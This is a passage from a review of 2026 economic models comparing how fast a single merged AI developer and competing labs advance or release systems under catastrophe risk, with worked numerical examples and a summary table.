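A single owner is not always the slowest. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety improves at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. A catastrophe can happen only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. Firms can therefore avoid all risk of catastrophe by pacing, which means advancing no faster than safety does.

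Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year at top speed raises a firm's profit by 10% and lowers its rival's by 4%, and that safety improves at half of top speed. In the simplest version of the model, the danger is the same no matter how far the leader is ahead of safety.

- If the danger is below 3% a year, neither firm will pace for long, because racing is worth more.
- Between 3% and 5%, the firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.
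- Above 5%, a firm would hold back for a while even if its rival kept racing, so permanent racing by both is no longer stable.

The lower limit comes from what the firms gain when they advance together. Each gains 10% from its own progress and loses 4% to its rival's, so a year at full speed is worth 6% and half speed would give up 3%. A firm with no rival would keep all 10% and give up 5% at half speed, so it would go at full speed until the danger reached 5% a year. If the danger were between 3% and 5%, two rivals that expected each other to hold back would go at half speed, while a lone firm would go at full speed.

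However, a merged lab might not gain the full 10%, because it would lose any part of each firm's gain that came from taking the other's customers. If it gained only 6% from a year's progress, it would start pacing at 3%, a level at which two rivals might still be racing. The ranking therefore depends on how much of the profit from a better model comes from market growth and how much from customers who switch.

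Secrecy makes it harder for firms to hold back. If each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, either firm can race in private and build a lead before the other responds. At some intermediate levels of danger, the firms can keep holding back only if this delay is short enough. Holding back would therefore be difficult for labs that use their best models internally for months before release. A merged project would remove this problem among a country's own labs, but separate labs could also reduce it by letting outsiders inspect their unreleased models.

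*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same fixed speed and each decide when to stop for good. If the firms can see each other stop, at least one always goes as far as a monopolist would. Rivals go at most 15% further than the monopolist in an example where better technology lowers production costs, but they could go about 80% further in another where profit depends more on which firm is ahead. If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may keep going forever.

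In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two rivals can be slower than one firm because a firm that has only slowed down can punish the other by racing again. Rivals in *Racing to Ruin* never stop earlier than a monopolist would, since a firm that has stopped for good cannot punish the other for continuing.

### Models of when to release

Other papers take the technology as given, or as improving at a fixed rate, and model when firms will release it. In these models, rivals usually release it sooner than a single owner would, but that does not mean they develop it sooner.

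In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preliminary paper by Qi (2026), competition makes firms release systems much earlier but doesn't help them reach any given quality sooner. The model assumes that quality depends only on how long a firm has worked on its system, and that the first firm to release gets a larger share of the market. If that share is 60%, the discount rate is 10% a year, and each year of work closes 63% of the remaining gap to the best possible system, a monopolist would release after 29 months, at 91% of the maximum quality. A firm with a rival would release after about nine months, at 51%.

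Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two players in a race where the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe hurts both equally. Suppose winning is worth 100 if there is no catastrophe, and whoever deploys first has a 20% chance of causing one, in which case each player loses 1,000. The first to deploy expects to lose 120 and the other expects to lose 200, so each wants to go first. The size of the loss from a catastrophe does not affect this choice, because a player bears it whoever deploys first. A single owner of both players would wait, since waiting avoids the whole loss.

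This result holds only if each player believes the other will deploy anyway. If waiting could persuade the other to wait, as it can in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the severity of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan proposes making the winner share the prize or pay for the damage. If the players merged, they would share the prize completely.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that rivalry can cause either premature release or too much delay. In the model, two firms choose whether to release a possibly unsafe system now or test it first and release it later. The firm that releases first keeps a larger share of the market, but everyone can see whether its system was safe.

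In two examples of this, there is a 30% chance that the firms' systems are unsafe, and the systems share any flaws. A safe system earns the whole market 1 in each of two periods.

In the example of premature release, tests are perfect, an accident costs 3, and the first firm keeps 90% of the market. A joint owner would test first and expect to earn 0.7, or 0.35 per firm. But a firm that released early while the other was testing would expect to earn 0.43, so both release untested systems and expect only 0.25 each.

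In the example of delay, tests provide no information, an accident causes a loss of 4, and the first firm keeps 60%. A joint owner would release immediately because it could withdraw an unsafe system after one period, and it would expect to earn 0.2. A rival that went first alone would expect to lose 0.08, so each would prefer the other to take the risk, and neither ever releases anything.

AI labs have released models every few weeks in 2026, so they do not seem to be waiting for each other. They could start to wait if every lab considered a system dangerous and none could test it well.

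### Where the models agree

In most of these models, a single owner is more cautious than competing labs because it bears the whole loss from a catastrophe and has nobody to beat. The models make different assumptions about compute, safety and the prize for winning.

| Model | Compute | Safety | Prize | One owner compared with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan | Each lab has its own, which grows steadily | Knowledge grows with time | One contest, plus some value for every survivor | Much slower if the danger is high |
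| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A fixed pool of resources | Competes with speed for resources | Large value for being first | Slower |
| Fudenberg and Koh, on pacing | Not included | Improves by itself | Profits that keep growing with capability | Slower or faster |
| Fudenberg and Koh, on stopping | Not included | Does not improve | Profits that keep growing with capability | Stops at the same point or earlier |
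| Polborn | Not included | A choice of restrictions | One contest | More careful |
| Qi | Not included | Improves with development time | A larger market share for the first | Releases later |
| Tan | Not included | Improves with research | Nearly everything for the winner | Releases later |
| Choi and colleagues | Not included | Firms learn from tests or a rival's release | A larger market share for the first | Releases later, or sometimes earlier |

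The models' agreement is weaker evidence than so many papers would normally provide, because nearly all of them assume that a catastrophe would hurt every developer and that rivals neglect part of the harm. A single owner that did not believe in the danger would have no reason for this caution. Most of the models also leave out compute, so they can't be used to compare the effect of the owner's caution with the gain from pooling the labs' chips.
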